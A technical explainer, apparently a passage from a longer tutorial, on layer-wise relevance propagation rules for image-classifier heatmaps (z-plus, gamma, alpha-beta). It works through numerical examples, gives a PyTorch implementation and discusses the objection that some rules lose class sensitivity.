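In the other case, the root points move with the activations, as they do under z-plus. If the first activation of the example neuron rises from 4 to 5, its root point shifts from about (3.33, 1.67, 5) to (3.57, 1.43, 5). Sixt and Landgraf show that the relevance one layer further down then depends on how fast the root point moves. The theory does not limit that speed, so a suitable choice of moving root points can produce any explanation. Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but each layer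 would then add higher-order derivatives.

The shortcut for deep networks adds another problem, because the factor c_k is at best constant within one linear region, and nothing guarantees that the root points lie in that region. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points, which must be equal if the points share a region. All four rules they tried, including z-plus, produced root points where the gradients differed. For the gamma rule with gamma set to 1, the gradients matched in only 38.7% of cases. A small random network is enough for a counterexample, but we can't tell from it how large the resulting errors are in a trained classifier.

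The arithmetic suggests that the ratio R_l/p_l can change substantially when a neuron's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. Suppose neuron l in the layer above has a positive sum p_l of 6 and a negative sum of −5, and neuron k supplies 0.5 of the 6. If R_l is proportional to the activation of l, the ratio is proportional to 1/6. Moving neuron k to its root point switches it off, and the ratio falls by almost half, to 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, although k supplied only a twelfth of the positive input. Treating the ratio as constant is therefore a poor approximation at such neurons, which also cause problems for the basic rule.

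### What is left of the justification

For a single neuron with a non-positive bias, the expansion is correct. The neuron is linear while it is active, so a root point at the edge of its active range, with the slope taken from the active side, gives an exact split. But many other root points do too. For the example neuron, with activations of 4, 2 and 5, at least four rules from this literature each correspond to such a root point.

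| Rule | Root point | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (0, 0, 0) | 4, 2, −5 |
| W²-rule | (11/3, 5/3, 16/3) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | (8/3, 4/3, 4) | 4/3, 2/3, −1 |
| Z-plus | (10/3, 5/3, 5) | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |

Each of these points brings the input sum to exactly zero without a negative activation. The nearest belongs to the w²-rule, which gives relevance to the input that inhibited the neuron. Alpha2-beta1 doesn't always have an admissible root, since weak cancellation pushes its root point below zero, and Samek and colleagues list alpha1-beta0 as the only alpha-beta setting with a deep Taylor derivation. Still, the choice of search segment singles out z-plus, not the requirement that activations be non-negative. That segment leaves the inhibiting inputs unchanged, so the derivation assumes from the start that they get no relevance.

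Sixt and Landgraf contrast deep Taylor decomposition with Shapley values, which divide a payoff among players and follow uniquely from four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms. Samek and colleagues had themselves written that the field lacks an accepted mathematical definition of an explanation.

The proofs that z-plus conserves relevance and keeps it non-negative still hold, because they use only the formula for the shares. Excitation backprop doesn't depend on Taylor expansions either. Z-plus is therefore still well defined and has useful properties, but users have to justify it by those properties and its performance.

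Researchers also disagree about how well alpha1-beta0 performs. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition and several related methods hardly depend on a network's later layers, an objection covered in its own section below. But Samek and colleagues chose alpha1-beta0 for a network that answers questions about pictures of simple 3D objects, because it had beaten a composite there. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same kind and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps changed with the question but looked the same when the answer being explained was wrong. The network combines the question with every pair of image positions, and they think this lets the right object stand out even though the heatmap ignores the final layers.

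LRP's developers have responded to tests of this general type. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) discuss experiments that replace a network's upper layers with random weights, on the assumption that the heatmap should change. They argue that strongly active neurons are likely to keep contributing strongly after the replacement, so a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same, and that pure noise would get a top score on such a test. This is a reasonable warning about the experiments, but it doesn't affect the proofs about root points.

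## The gamma rule, which strengthens positive contributions by degrees

The basic rule counts negative contributions in full, and z-plus drops them. The gamma rule covers the range between the two with a single parameter. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) introduced it in their overview chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, leaves the negative weights alone, and then splits relevance in the same way as the basic rule:

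R_j = Σ_k [ a_j (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ·w_ik⁺) ] · R_k, with γ ≥ 0

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The rule assumes that no activation is negative, so a positive weight always means a positive contribution. Networks with negative activations need a generalized version.

With γ = 0.25, the example neuron's contributions of +4, +2 and −5 become +5, +2.5 and −5, which add up to 2.5. If the neuron's relevance is 1, its inputs get 2, 1 and −2.

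| Gamma | Strengthened contributions | Their sum | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | 4, 2, −5 | 1 | 4, 2, −5 |
| 0.1 | 4.4, 2.2, −5 | 1.6 | 2.75, 1.375, −3.125 |
| 0.25 | 5, 2.5, −5 | 2.5 | 2, 1, −2 |
| 1 | 8, 4, −5 | 7 | 8/7, 4/7, −5/7 |
| 10 | 44, 22, −5 | 61 | 0.72, 0.36, −0.08 |
| No upper limit (z-plus) | | | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |

The shares in each row add up to 1, because the same strengthened contributions appear in the numerator and the denominator. The first input always gets twice as much as the second, since gamma multiplies both by the same factor.

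Although the gamma rule is meant to favor positive contributions, it lowers their shares, here from 4 to 2 for the first input. Raising γ from 0 to 0.25 multiplies that input's numerator by 1.25 but the denominator by 2.5, because the −5 in the denominator stays the same. Maess and colleagues prove that for every active ReLU neuron with contributions of both signs, all the shares shrink in absolute value as gamma grows, so the positive contributions gain only relative to the negative ones.

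### Why use an adjustable parameter

Maess and colleagues describe the preference for positive contributions in the 2019 chapter as a way to stabilize heatmaps. Z-plus applies this preference at full strength. Gamma lets a user keep some counter-evidence in the heatmap by accepting some noise. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which compares explanation methods on a simple chaotic system and on geoscience problems, likewise places gamma between the symmetric rules and alpha-beta, "emphasising positive contributions without discarding negative evidence".

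The drawback is that the user has to choose gamma. The values in use are small. The tutorial by Montavon uses 0.1 in a small network for handwritten digits and 0.25 in the lower convolutional layers of VGG-16, which is also the default in Zennit. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.3 in the convolutional layers and 0.1 in the fully connected layers of networks that forecast electricity prices.

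A small gamma can still have a large effect, depending on the cancellation ratio c_k. Compared with the basic rule, and leaving biases aside, the gamma rule multiplies every negative share of neuron k by

(1 − c_k) / (1 − c_k + γ)

and every positive share by 1 + γ times as much. For the example neuron with γ = 0.25, the factors are 0.4 and 0.5, which turn 4, 2 and −5 into 2, 1 and −2.

The effect depends on the size of gamma relative to 1 − c_k. At a neuron with a cancellation ratio of 0.95, a gamma of 0.05 halves the negative shares. At a neuron with a ratio of 1/6, the same gamma reduces them by about 6%. The rule therefore acts mainly on neurons whose inputs nearly cancel and leaves the others almost as they were under the basic rule.

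### Biases and the denominator

Montavon's tutorial and Bley and colleagues treat the bias as an extra input neuron with an activation of 1. The rule then strengthens a positive bias along with the positive weights, and the bias takes a share of the relevance. For a neuron with contributions of +4, +2 and −1 and a bias of −4, a gamma of 0.25 assigns relevance of 2, 1 and −0.4 to the inputs and −1.6 to the bias. The layer below receives 2.6 in total, compared with 5 under the basic rule and 1.8 under alpha2-beta1.

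Including the bias also keeps the denominator positive. At an active neuron, the denominator equals the input sum plus γ times the positive total, so it is never smaller than the input sum. The ε-rule also enlarges the denominator, but this loses relevance. The gamma rule changes the numerators to match, so it loses only the relevance assigned to the bias.

Maess and colleagues leave the bias out of their formula, as do Binder and colleagues in their analysis of value bounds. The inputs then receive exactly R_k in total, but a neuron that is active only because of its bias can have a negative denominator. Suppose a neuron has contributions of +4 and −5 and a bias of +2. With γ = 0.1 and no bias in the denominator, the sum is 4.4 − 5 = −0.6. The input with the positive contribution receives −7.3 times R_k, and the one with the negative contribution receives +8.3 times R_k. With the bias included,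 the sum is 4.4 − 5 + 2.2 = 1.6, and the inputs receive 2.75 and −3.125 times R_k, with 1.375 times R_k going to the bias.

Binder and colleagues warn that the denominator can come close to zero if gamma is too small. For their bounds, they assume that gamma is above 1 and that each neuron's negative total is smaller than √γ times its positive total. An active ReLU neuron without a bias always meets the condition on the totals, but a gamma above 1 is well outside the range people normally use.

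### The limit at z-plus

To see why the gamma rule approaches z-plus, divide the numerator and the denominator by 1 + γ. For one unit of relevance, an input with a positive contribution then gets

a_j w_jk / ( p_k + n_k/(1 + γ) )

and an input with a negative contribution gets

( a_j w_jk/(1 + γ) ) / ( p_k + n_k/(1 + γ) )

As gamma grows, n_k/(1 + γ) and the numerator of the second expression both go to zero. This leaves a_j w_jk / p_k for a positive contribution and zero for a negative one, which is the z-plus rule. The argument requires p_k > 0 and nonnegative activations.

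As gamma grows, the gamma rule approaches z-plus slowly if cancellation is strong. The negative shares of a neuron add up to −c_k/(1 + γ − c_k), so for large gamma they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/γ. At the example neuron, gamma has to exceed 83 before the inhibiting input's share is smaller in magnitude than 1% of the neuron's relevance. At the usual gamma of 0.25, this input still gets a share of −2, so the rule is far from z-plus there.

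If a neuron has no positive contributions, the proof fails because gamma has nothing to multiply. Contributions of −1 and −3 give shares of 1/4 and 3/4 for every gamma, and these shares are positive because the numerators and the denominator are all negative. Z-plus would give 0/0 for the same contributions. In a ReLU network without biases, this difference has no effect because the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to pass down.

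However, a positive bias can make such a neuron active. With a bias of +6, its input sum is 2. If the denominator includes the bias, then at γ = 1 the inputs receive −1/8 and −3/8 of the relevance and the bias receives 3/2. As gamma grows, the bias's share approaches 1. If the denominator excludes the bias, the inputs keep their shares of 1/4 and 3/4 for any gamma, so all the relevance goes to inputs that only inhibited the neuron. Binder and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by considering only neurons with some positive input.

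When a neuron has no negative contributions, gamma has no effect. The factor 1 + γ appears in every term and cancels, so the basic rule, the gamma rule and z-plus all give the same result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a trained network into a positive and a negative stream in which every weight is zero or above, so no neuron has negative contributions. It then applies the gamma rule with gamma set to 0, since a larger gamma would change nothing, and a tiny ε for numerical safety.

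### A root point that moves closer

The gamma rule can also be derived from deep Taylor decomposition, using a root point that depends on gamma. The search for this point starts at the actual activations and reduces each in proportion to its size, but 1 + γ times as fast for inputs with positive weights. For the example neuron, with activations of 4, 2 and 5 and weights of 1, 1 and −1, a gamma of 0.25 gives the root point (2, 1, 3). The activations therefore fall by 2, 1 and 2, and multiplying these reductions by the weights gives the shares 2, 1 and −2.

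| Rule | Root point | Distance from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | (0, 0, 0) | 6.7 |
| Gamma 0.25 | (2, 1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Gamma 1 | (20/7, 10/7, 30/7) | 1.5 |
| Z-plus | (10/3, 5/3, 5) | 0.75 |

Samek and colleagues attribute the benefit of the gamma rule to this closeness, as they do for the ε-rule. If a neuron has no bias, its activation at the root point is also never negative, whatever the value of gamma, whereas with alpha2-beta1 it can be. In deeper networks, though, Sixt and Landgraf's objection applies to the gamma rule as much as to z-plus.

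### How gamma relates to alpha and beta

The gamma and alpha-beta rules look quite different on paper, but at a single neuron they differ only in how they set the balance between positive and negative totals. Both divide the positive total among the positive contributions in proportion to their size, and both do the same with the negative total. For a neuron without a bias, the two totals under the gamma rule, per unit of relevance, are

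(1 + γ) / (1 + γ − c_k) and −c_k / (1 + γ − c_k)

Under the alpha-beta rule they are α and −β. In both cases the two totals add up to 1, so the rules agree whenever the ratio between the totals is the same. Setting (1 + γ)/c_k equal to α/β and solving for gamma gives

γ_k = c_k · α/β − 1

The alpha-beta rule is therefore a gamma rule with a separate gamma for each neuron. For alpha2-beta1, γ_k is 2c_k − 1. At the example neuron, c_k is 5/6, so γ_k is 2/3. The strengthened contributions are 20/3, 10/3 and −5, which add up to 5. Dividing by this sum gives shares of 4/3, 2/3 and −1, the same as under alpha2-beta1.

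At a cancellation ratio of 1/2, γ_k is zero and alpha2-beta1 equals the basic rule. Below 1/2, γ_k is negative, so alpha2-beta1 weakens the positive contributions. With contributions of +4, +2 and −1, γ_k is −2/3, and the rule cuts the positive contributions to a third of their size before it splits the relevance. Under alpha2-beta1, γ_k peaks just under 1, at neurons whose inputs almost cancel. Alpha1-beta0 corresponds to an infinite gamma, which agrees with the limit at z-plus.

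| Contributions | c_k | Gamma 0.25, totals | Gamma 1, totals | Alpha2-beta1, totals | Gamma equivalent to alpha2-beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +2, −1 | 1/6 | +1.15 and −0.15 | +1.09 and −0.09 | +2 and −1 | −2/3 |
| +4, +2, −3 | 1/2 | +1.67 and −0.67 | +1.33 and −0.33 | +2 and −1 | 0 |
| +4, +2, −5 | 5/6 | +3 and −2 | +1.71 and −0.71 | +2 and −1 | 2/3 |

The gamma rule strengthens positive contributions by the same factor at every neuron, so the negative total depends on each neuron's inputs, whereas the alpha-beta rule fixes the negative total and the factor varies from neuron to neuron.

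When cancellation is weak, the gamma rule seems more sensible than alpha2-beta1. If the −1 in the first row of the table shrinks to −0.001, its share under γ = 0.25 shrinks to about −0.0001 and reaches zero smoothly as the contribution disappears, while its share under alpha2-beta1 stays at −1. The gamma rule also never gives an input a larger share, in absolute value, than the basic rule does, but alpha2-beta1 sometimes does.

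The alpha-beta rule has the advantage when cancellation is strong, because its totals are known in advance. Under the gamma rule, the negative total approaches 1/γ as c_k approaches 1, so it can grow to almost 4 with a gamma of 0.25. With that gamma, any neuron with a cancellation ratio above 0.625 passes down more negative relevance than it would under alpha2-beta1, where the negative total is 1. A gamma of 1 keeps the negative total below 1 at every neuron, so alpha2-beta1 always passes down more negative relevance.

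This also makes it hard to convert a setting for one rule into a setting for the other. No single gamma reproduces alpha2-beta1 across a layer unless all neurons in the layer have the same cancellation ratio.

### One forward pass and one gradient call

Programs can compute the gamma rule without working out each share separately. Montavon's tutorial uses four steps for each layer, starting from the activations stored when the network processed the image:

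1. Run the layer forward with strengthened weights, which gives a sum z_k for each upper neuron.
2. Divide each upper neuron's relevance by its sum: s_k = R_k / z_k.
3. Send these values back through the strengthened weights: q_j = Σ_k (w_jk + γ·w_jk⁺) · s_k.
4. Multiply by the activation: R_j = a_j · q_j.

For the example neuron with γ = 0.25, the strengthened weights are 1.25, 1.25 and −1. The forward pass gives z = 2.5. Dividing the relevance of 1 by z gives s = 0.4. The backward step gives 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4. Multiplying these by the activations 4, 2 and 5 gives the shares 2, 1 and −2.

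In a fully connected layer, the backward step is a matrix multiplication. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at many positions, so writing out its full weight matrix would be wasteful. But q_j is also the derivative of Σ_k z_k·s_k with respect to a_j, provided that s_k stays constant. Deep learning libraries such as PyTorch compute derivatives of this kind automatically, so the backward step needs only one gradient call. In PyTorch, the procedure for one layer looks like this:

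```python
# boosted: a copy of the layer in which every weight and bias p
# has become p + gamma * max(p, 0)
act = stored_activation.detach().requires_grad_(True)
total = boosted(act) + 1e-9                 # step 1
ratio = (relevance_above / total).detach()  # step 2
(total * ratio).sum().backward()            # step 3
relevance_below = act.detach() * act.grad   # step 4
```

The call to `detach` in step 2 keeps the ratio constant. Without it, `total * ratio` would equal the relevance from the layer above, which doesn't depend on this layer's activations, so every derivative would be zero.

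The strengthened weights affect only how relevance is split. The activations come from the original network, so the procedure still explains the original output, and strengthening the weights in one layer doesn't change the activations in the next. Setting gamma to zero turns the same code into the basic rule, and adding a larger constant to the total gives the ε-rule. The tutorial can therefore switch rules between layers by changing two short functions. An alpha-beta rule with a beta above zero takes more work because it needs the positive and negative sums separately.

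The tutorial treats max-pooling layers as average pooling when it propagates relevance backward, and gamma makes no difference there because averaging uses only positive weights. The loop stops one layer above the pixels, and the tutorial uses the z-B rule for the final step to the pixels.

Because step 4 multiplies by the activation, an input of zero gets no relevance at any gamma. This seldom matters for images, since the pixels usually have their own rule. It was a problem for Bley and colleagues, who wanted to know which past prices, demand figures, and wind and solar output made a price forecast uncertain. In their data, a zero could be as informative as any other value. Before training, they replaced each input value x with the four values 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x. At most one of these can be zero, so every input could receive some relevance.

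## The objection that these rules lose the class being explained

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested the z-plus rule on VGG-16 with a photograph of a zebra next to an elephant. The heatmap for each class should mark only that animal, but the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals.

They used z-plus in every layer except the first, where they used the z-B rule. For each ImageNet picture, they also explained the three classes that the network ranked highest, plus a mixture of ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four heatmaps of a picture were almost identical for AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For a picture that VGG-16 classified as a toyshop, z-plus also gave nearly the same heatmap for eight different neurons in the first fully connected layer. Covering one patch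 of the picture, however, could switch off one of these neurons and barely affect another.

A heatmap like this shows what the network responded to, but not why it scored one class above another. The fault is easy to miss on ImageNet because most pictures have one main object, so a heatmap that marks the foreground usually looks right.

### Why the heatmaps become alike

Sixt and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about infinite sequences of non-negative matrices that approach a limit. Under z-plus, the layer matrices from the first section, which have one column of shares for each upper neuron, are non-negative. If the limit of such a sequence has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product of all the matrices in the sequence has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector.

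The choice of class only determines which columns of the product get relevance. If all columns point in the same direction, every class has the same heatmap up to a constant factor. Under z-plus, that factor is the class score because the rule conserves relevance. Scaling the heatmap's colors removes this factor.

The proof can be understood geometrically. Each column of a product of two matrices is a mixture of the first matrix's columns, weighted by the second matrix. If no weight is negative, the mixture stays inside the cone that those columns span. Each further layer mixes again and narrows the cone, until only one direction is left. Negative weights allow a mixture to leave the cone.

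A network with two neurons per layer is enough to show the narrowing. In every layer, the first neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 0.3 to the second, while the second neuron passes 0.4 and 0.6. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and class B starts with all of it on the second. The table shows half the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' relevance, which starts at 1. For comparison, it also includes a network with signed fractions of 1.4 and −0.4 for the first neuron and −0.4 and 1.4 for the second.

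| Layers passed | Non-negative: class A | Non-negative: class B | Difference | Signed: class A | Signed: class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.3 | 1.40, −0.40 | −0.40, 1.40 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.09 | 2.12, −1.12 | −1.12, 2.12 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 0.5725, 0.4275 | 0.5700, 0.4300 | 0.0024 | 9.95, −8.95 | −8.95, 9.95 | 18.9 |

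In the non-negative network, the difference shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each layer. This is because both neurons pass at least 0.4 of their relevance to the first neuron below and at least 0.3 to the second, so they distribute 0.7 of it identically and only the remaining 0.3 differently. In the signed network, the difference and the total absolute relevance both grow by a factor of 1.8 per layer, so here the amplification that makes heatmaps noisy also keeps the classes distinguishable.

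The theorem's conditions also matter, because z-plus loses the class only insofar as neurons for different classes draw support from the same inputs. Neurons in a fully connected layer nearly always do. Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if they have no nonzero entry in common, which means that the two neurons share no supporting input. For example, the signed fractions in the table could come from applying the basic rule to two neurons that each have contributions of +7 and −2, with the inputs swapped. Under z-plus, each neuron would pass all its relevance to a different input, and the classes would stay completely separate at any depth.

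Real networks also have a finite number of layers, so we can't use the theorem alone to work out how similar their heatmaps must be. That depends on the overlap at each layer, and we can only find out by measuring.

Gu and colleagues had a different explanation. Only active neurons, and only the winners in max-pooling layers, can receive relevance, and these are the same for every class. They concluded that this fixed pattern determines the heatmap. Sixt and colleagues reject this account. The basic rule uses the same active neurons and winners, but its heatmaps change with the class, so the fixed pattern can't be the whole cause.

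### How the rules compare at a pair of neurons

The example neuron from earlier sections has contributions of +4, +2 and −5. Suppose a second neuron, which matters for another class, has contributions of +4, −5 and +2 from the same inputs. The first input contributes equally to both neurons, but the other two contribute with opposite signs. The table shows how much the neurons' relevance differs one layer down when each starts with a relevance of 1.

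| Rule | First neuron's shares | Second neuron's shares | Difference | Difference divided by total absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 4, 2, −5 | 4, −5, 2 | 7 | 0.64 |
| Gamma 0.25 | 2, 1, −2 | 2, −2, 1 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Alpha2-beta1 | 4/3, 2/3, −1 | 4/3, −1, 2/3 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Gamma 1 | 8/7, 4/7, −5/7 | 8/7, −5/7, 4/7 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| Z-plus | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

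The last column is the fairer comparison, since a viewer sees colors scaled to the heatmap's overall magnitude. By that measure, z-plus loses about half of the contrast that the basic rule preserves, and a small gamma loses very little. The inputs that best separate the two neurons support one and inhibit the other, and z-plus discards the inhibiting contributions.

The theorem covers only the last row. With a finite gamma, or a beta above zero, the matrices have negative entries and the proof no longer applies, so whether such rules lose the class has to be tested by experiment.

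### What Sixt, Granz and Landgraf measured

The experiments used two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. One experiment compared the heatmap for the correct class with that for a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The similarity was very close to 1 for alpha1-beta0 and the other methods that lose the class, and between about 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists this comparison among the usual measures of whether an explanation depends on the class.

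Another experiment tested the backward pass directly. The experimenters propagated two random relevance vectors from an upper layer toward the pixels and recorded the cosine similarity between them at each layer, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Because the starting vectors are unrelated to any class, a value near 1 means that the lower layers would turn almost any signal from above into the same heatmap.

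Every method except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input, reached at least 0.99. The median for alpha1-beta0 was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network, so the convergence doesn't need a very deep network.

Alpha2-beta1 also converged, despite its negative entries. Alpha5-beta4, which passes down nine units of absolute relevance for each unit received, converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50.

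A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose each neuron divides its relevance among N inputs, in shares that vary randomly around an average of 1/N. When many neurons pass relevance to the same input, the random parts partly cancel, but the average part remains because relevance is conserved. The difference between two classes, relative to this common part, is then multiplied by about (α + β)/√N at each layer, where α + β is the sum of the absolute shares. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 512 channels has 4,608 inputs, so the factor is about 0.04 for alpha2-beta1 and 0.13 for alpha5-beta4. Under the basic rule with random weights, positive and negative contributions cancel so strongly that the absolute shares sum to about √N, so the factor is about 1 and the difference doesn't shrink. Trained weights aren't random, so these numbers give only the order of magnitude, but they indicate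 that alpha2-beta1's sum of 3 is small for a wide layer.

### Tests with randomized weights

Concern about class sensitivity predates the theorem. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass. They found that this step makes the images readable but also less sensitive to the class.

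In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that became widely known. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back toward the input, and compares the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that stays the same doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it can't help anyone find faults in the network. The second test trains a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

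The plain gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, with heatmaps that hardly changed however many layers were randomized. Gradient times input, which equals the basic rule in a ReLU network without biases, had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the pixel scores soon had no relation to the original signs. Adebayo and colleagues did not test z-plus or alpha-beta. Sixt and colleagues extended the weight test to these rules and found that alpha1-beta0 heatmaps stayed nearly the same even when convolutional layers were randomized.

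The main defense came from LRP's developers, Binder and colleagues, who argued that pure noise would do best on such a test and that a faithful heatmap should stay partly the same. Their argument about noise uses the formula for SSIM, which includes the covariance between two heatmaps. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, and no pair of heatmaps with a non-negative covariance can have a lower expected similarity. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for a normalized squared error, so switching to either measure doesn't remove the advantage for noise.

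They argue that if the layers not yet randomized don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can respond to it, whatever its weights. A faithful heatmap should therefore give the patch little relevance both before and after randomization. They kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomized the rest five times. They then applied a composite with a large gamma in the lowest convolutional layers, a gradually smaller one in those above, and the basic rule in the fully connected layers. Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed visible in the heatmaps in every run, while the lake and the grass stayed blank.

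They also calculate how likely random weights are to reverse the order of importance. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the first group's total contribution to a neuron with random weights is positive, the second group's contribution has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. If the second group has nine times as many neurons, this limit rises to about 9%. In networks with skip connections, randomizing one layer may also change the output very little. When they randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong.

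They also compared the randomization test with one that blurs the patches of a picture a method marks as most relevant and measures how far the prediction falls. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient-based methods in the blurring test, despite doing worse in the randomization test.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. They also apply to the similarities of 0.4 to 0.8 in the random-class experiment, because some of that difference may be noise. But Binder and colleagues still accept the randomization test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a heatmap at all, and they don't discuss the rank-one theorem. Most of their objections don't apply to the comparison between classes, because it leaves the trained network intact. Their point about unresponsive lower layers still applies,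 because grass that no neuron responds to should be blank for every class, but it can't explain why a zebra lights up in the explanation of "elephant".

### A rival account of the same behavior

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that both camps have missed the cause. The rank-one theorem requires non-negative matrices, so it doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which behaves much like z-plus. They observe that both methods filter out negative terms. For a network with one hidden layer of many neurons whose random weights favor no direction, they prove that this filtering approximately reproduces the input image, because the weight vectors of the remaining neurons add up to the direction that activated them.

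Random weights can therefore leave a heatmap unchanged, because they still allow it to align with the picture. Zheng and colleagues then set most of the upper weights of VGG-16 to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in a linear layer. The z-plus heatmaps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the theorem, which they read as implying that no change to the top layers should matter.

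The experiment is inconclusive. After such a drastic removal, many neurons share few or no supporting inputs, or have none at all, and the theorem excludes these cases. The theorem also implies only that all classes share a heatmap, not what that heatmap looks like.

Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues counts against the argument from large activations. They started the backward pass of pretrained VGG-16 from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two heatmaps differed clearly when the pass started from a low layer but were practically the same when it started from a high one. They conclude that activation size does not explain why heatmaps stay stable. For z-plus, the rank-one theorem also predicts that heatmaps started from a high enough layer will match, because enough non-negative layers will turn any two starting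 vectors into one pattern.

### Subtracting the heatmap of the other classes

Gu and colleagues proposed a remedy that keeps z-plus and changes what it explains. They compute one heatmap R for the class of interest and another, R_dual, for its opposite, and keep the positive part of the difference:

R_CLRP = max(0, R − R_dual)

Contrastive LRP subtracts a heatmap for the opposite of "zebra" from the heatmap for "zebra". In the first version, the opposite is all the other classes, which divide the zebra's score equally among themselves. In the second, it is the same sign-reversed output neuron as in contrastive excitation backprop. Because z-plus conserves relevance, both heatmaps have the same total and can be subtracted without scaling.

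With either version, the heatmap for "zebra" marked only zebras and the heatmap for "elephant" marked only elephants, even in a picture with a herd of each. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, the strongest parts of the contrastive heatmaps also fell inside the box around the named object more often than the strongest parts of plain z-plus heatmaps did.

In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced a small square around the highest point of each heatmap with average pixel values and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell. On AlexNet, the drop increased from 0.162 with z-plus to 0.209 and 0.203 with the contrastive versions. On VGG-16, it barely changed, from 0.371 to 0.384 and 0.391. Guided backpropagation produced the largest drop on VGG-16, 0.448. It is known for ignoring the class, so this result suggests that the test measures how well a method finds the main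 object more than how well it tells classes apart.

Contrastive LRP works around the convergence that the theorem describes, but doesn't remove its cause. In the two-neuron example, subtracting class B from class A after five layers leaves +0.0024 and −0.0024. The positive value is on the first neuron, where class A started, so rescaling the colors makes the lost class visible again. But the difference passes through the same matrices, so in layers with many neurons, the differences between classes also lose detail with depth, until they consist of a few shared patterns. Sixt and colleagues similarly object that the subtraction leaves the convergence in place.

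It also explains why the network favored zebra over the alternatives. A later approach builds the contrast into the output being explained. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) finds that explaining a class's probability instead of its raw score gives a weighted contrast with the other classes. The probability depends on all the classes' scores, so more probable competing classes count for more.

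### Using the rules in early layers only

The reply most relevant to current practice is that z-plus doesn't have to be used in every layer. A composite can apply the basic rule, or a rule close to it, in the upper layers and favor positive contributions only near the pixels. The theorem remains true, but it then applies to a short stack of convolutional layers, which mix relevance only between neighboring positions.

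Two neurons at distant positions in a convolutional layer have no inputs in common, so their columns are at right angles and the theorem's condition fails for the layer as a whole. Sixt and colleagues distinguish convergence at single positions from convergence over the whole image. In VGG-16, a neuron at the end of the third of five convolutional blocks depends on a 40-by-40-pixel square of the 224-by-224-pixel image. If only the first three blocks use z-plus, that neuron's relevance stays within its square. If the upper layers have separated a zebra on the left from an elephant on the right, the relevance for the two animals therefore stays separate.

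The difference between filters at the same position can still disappear. Suppose the network recognizes two dog breeds by the head, one by the shape of the ears and the other by the texture of the fur. The upper layers may assign relevance to different filters there for each breed, but enough z-plus layers below will turn both assignments into nearly the same pattern of pixels. If one filter has a relevance of +3 and another −2, the pattern will have a total of about +1, and the viewer can't tell that there was evidence both for and against the class.

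The toyshop experiment fits this account. A neuron in the first fully connected layer receives input from every position in the picture, and z-plus spread the neuron's relevance over all the positions that supported it before that relevance reached the convolutional layers. With the basic rule in that one layer, the inputs that inhibited the neuron would have received negative relevance, and the eight heatmaps would probably have differed more.

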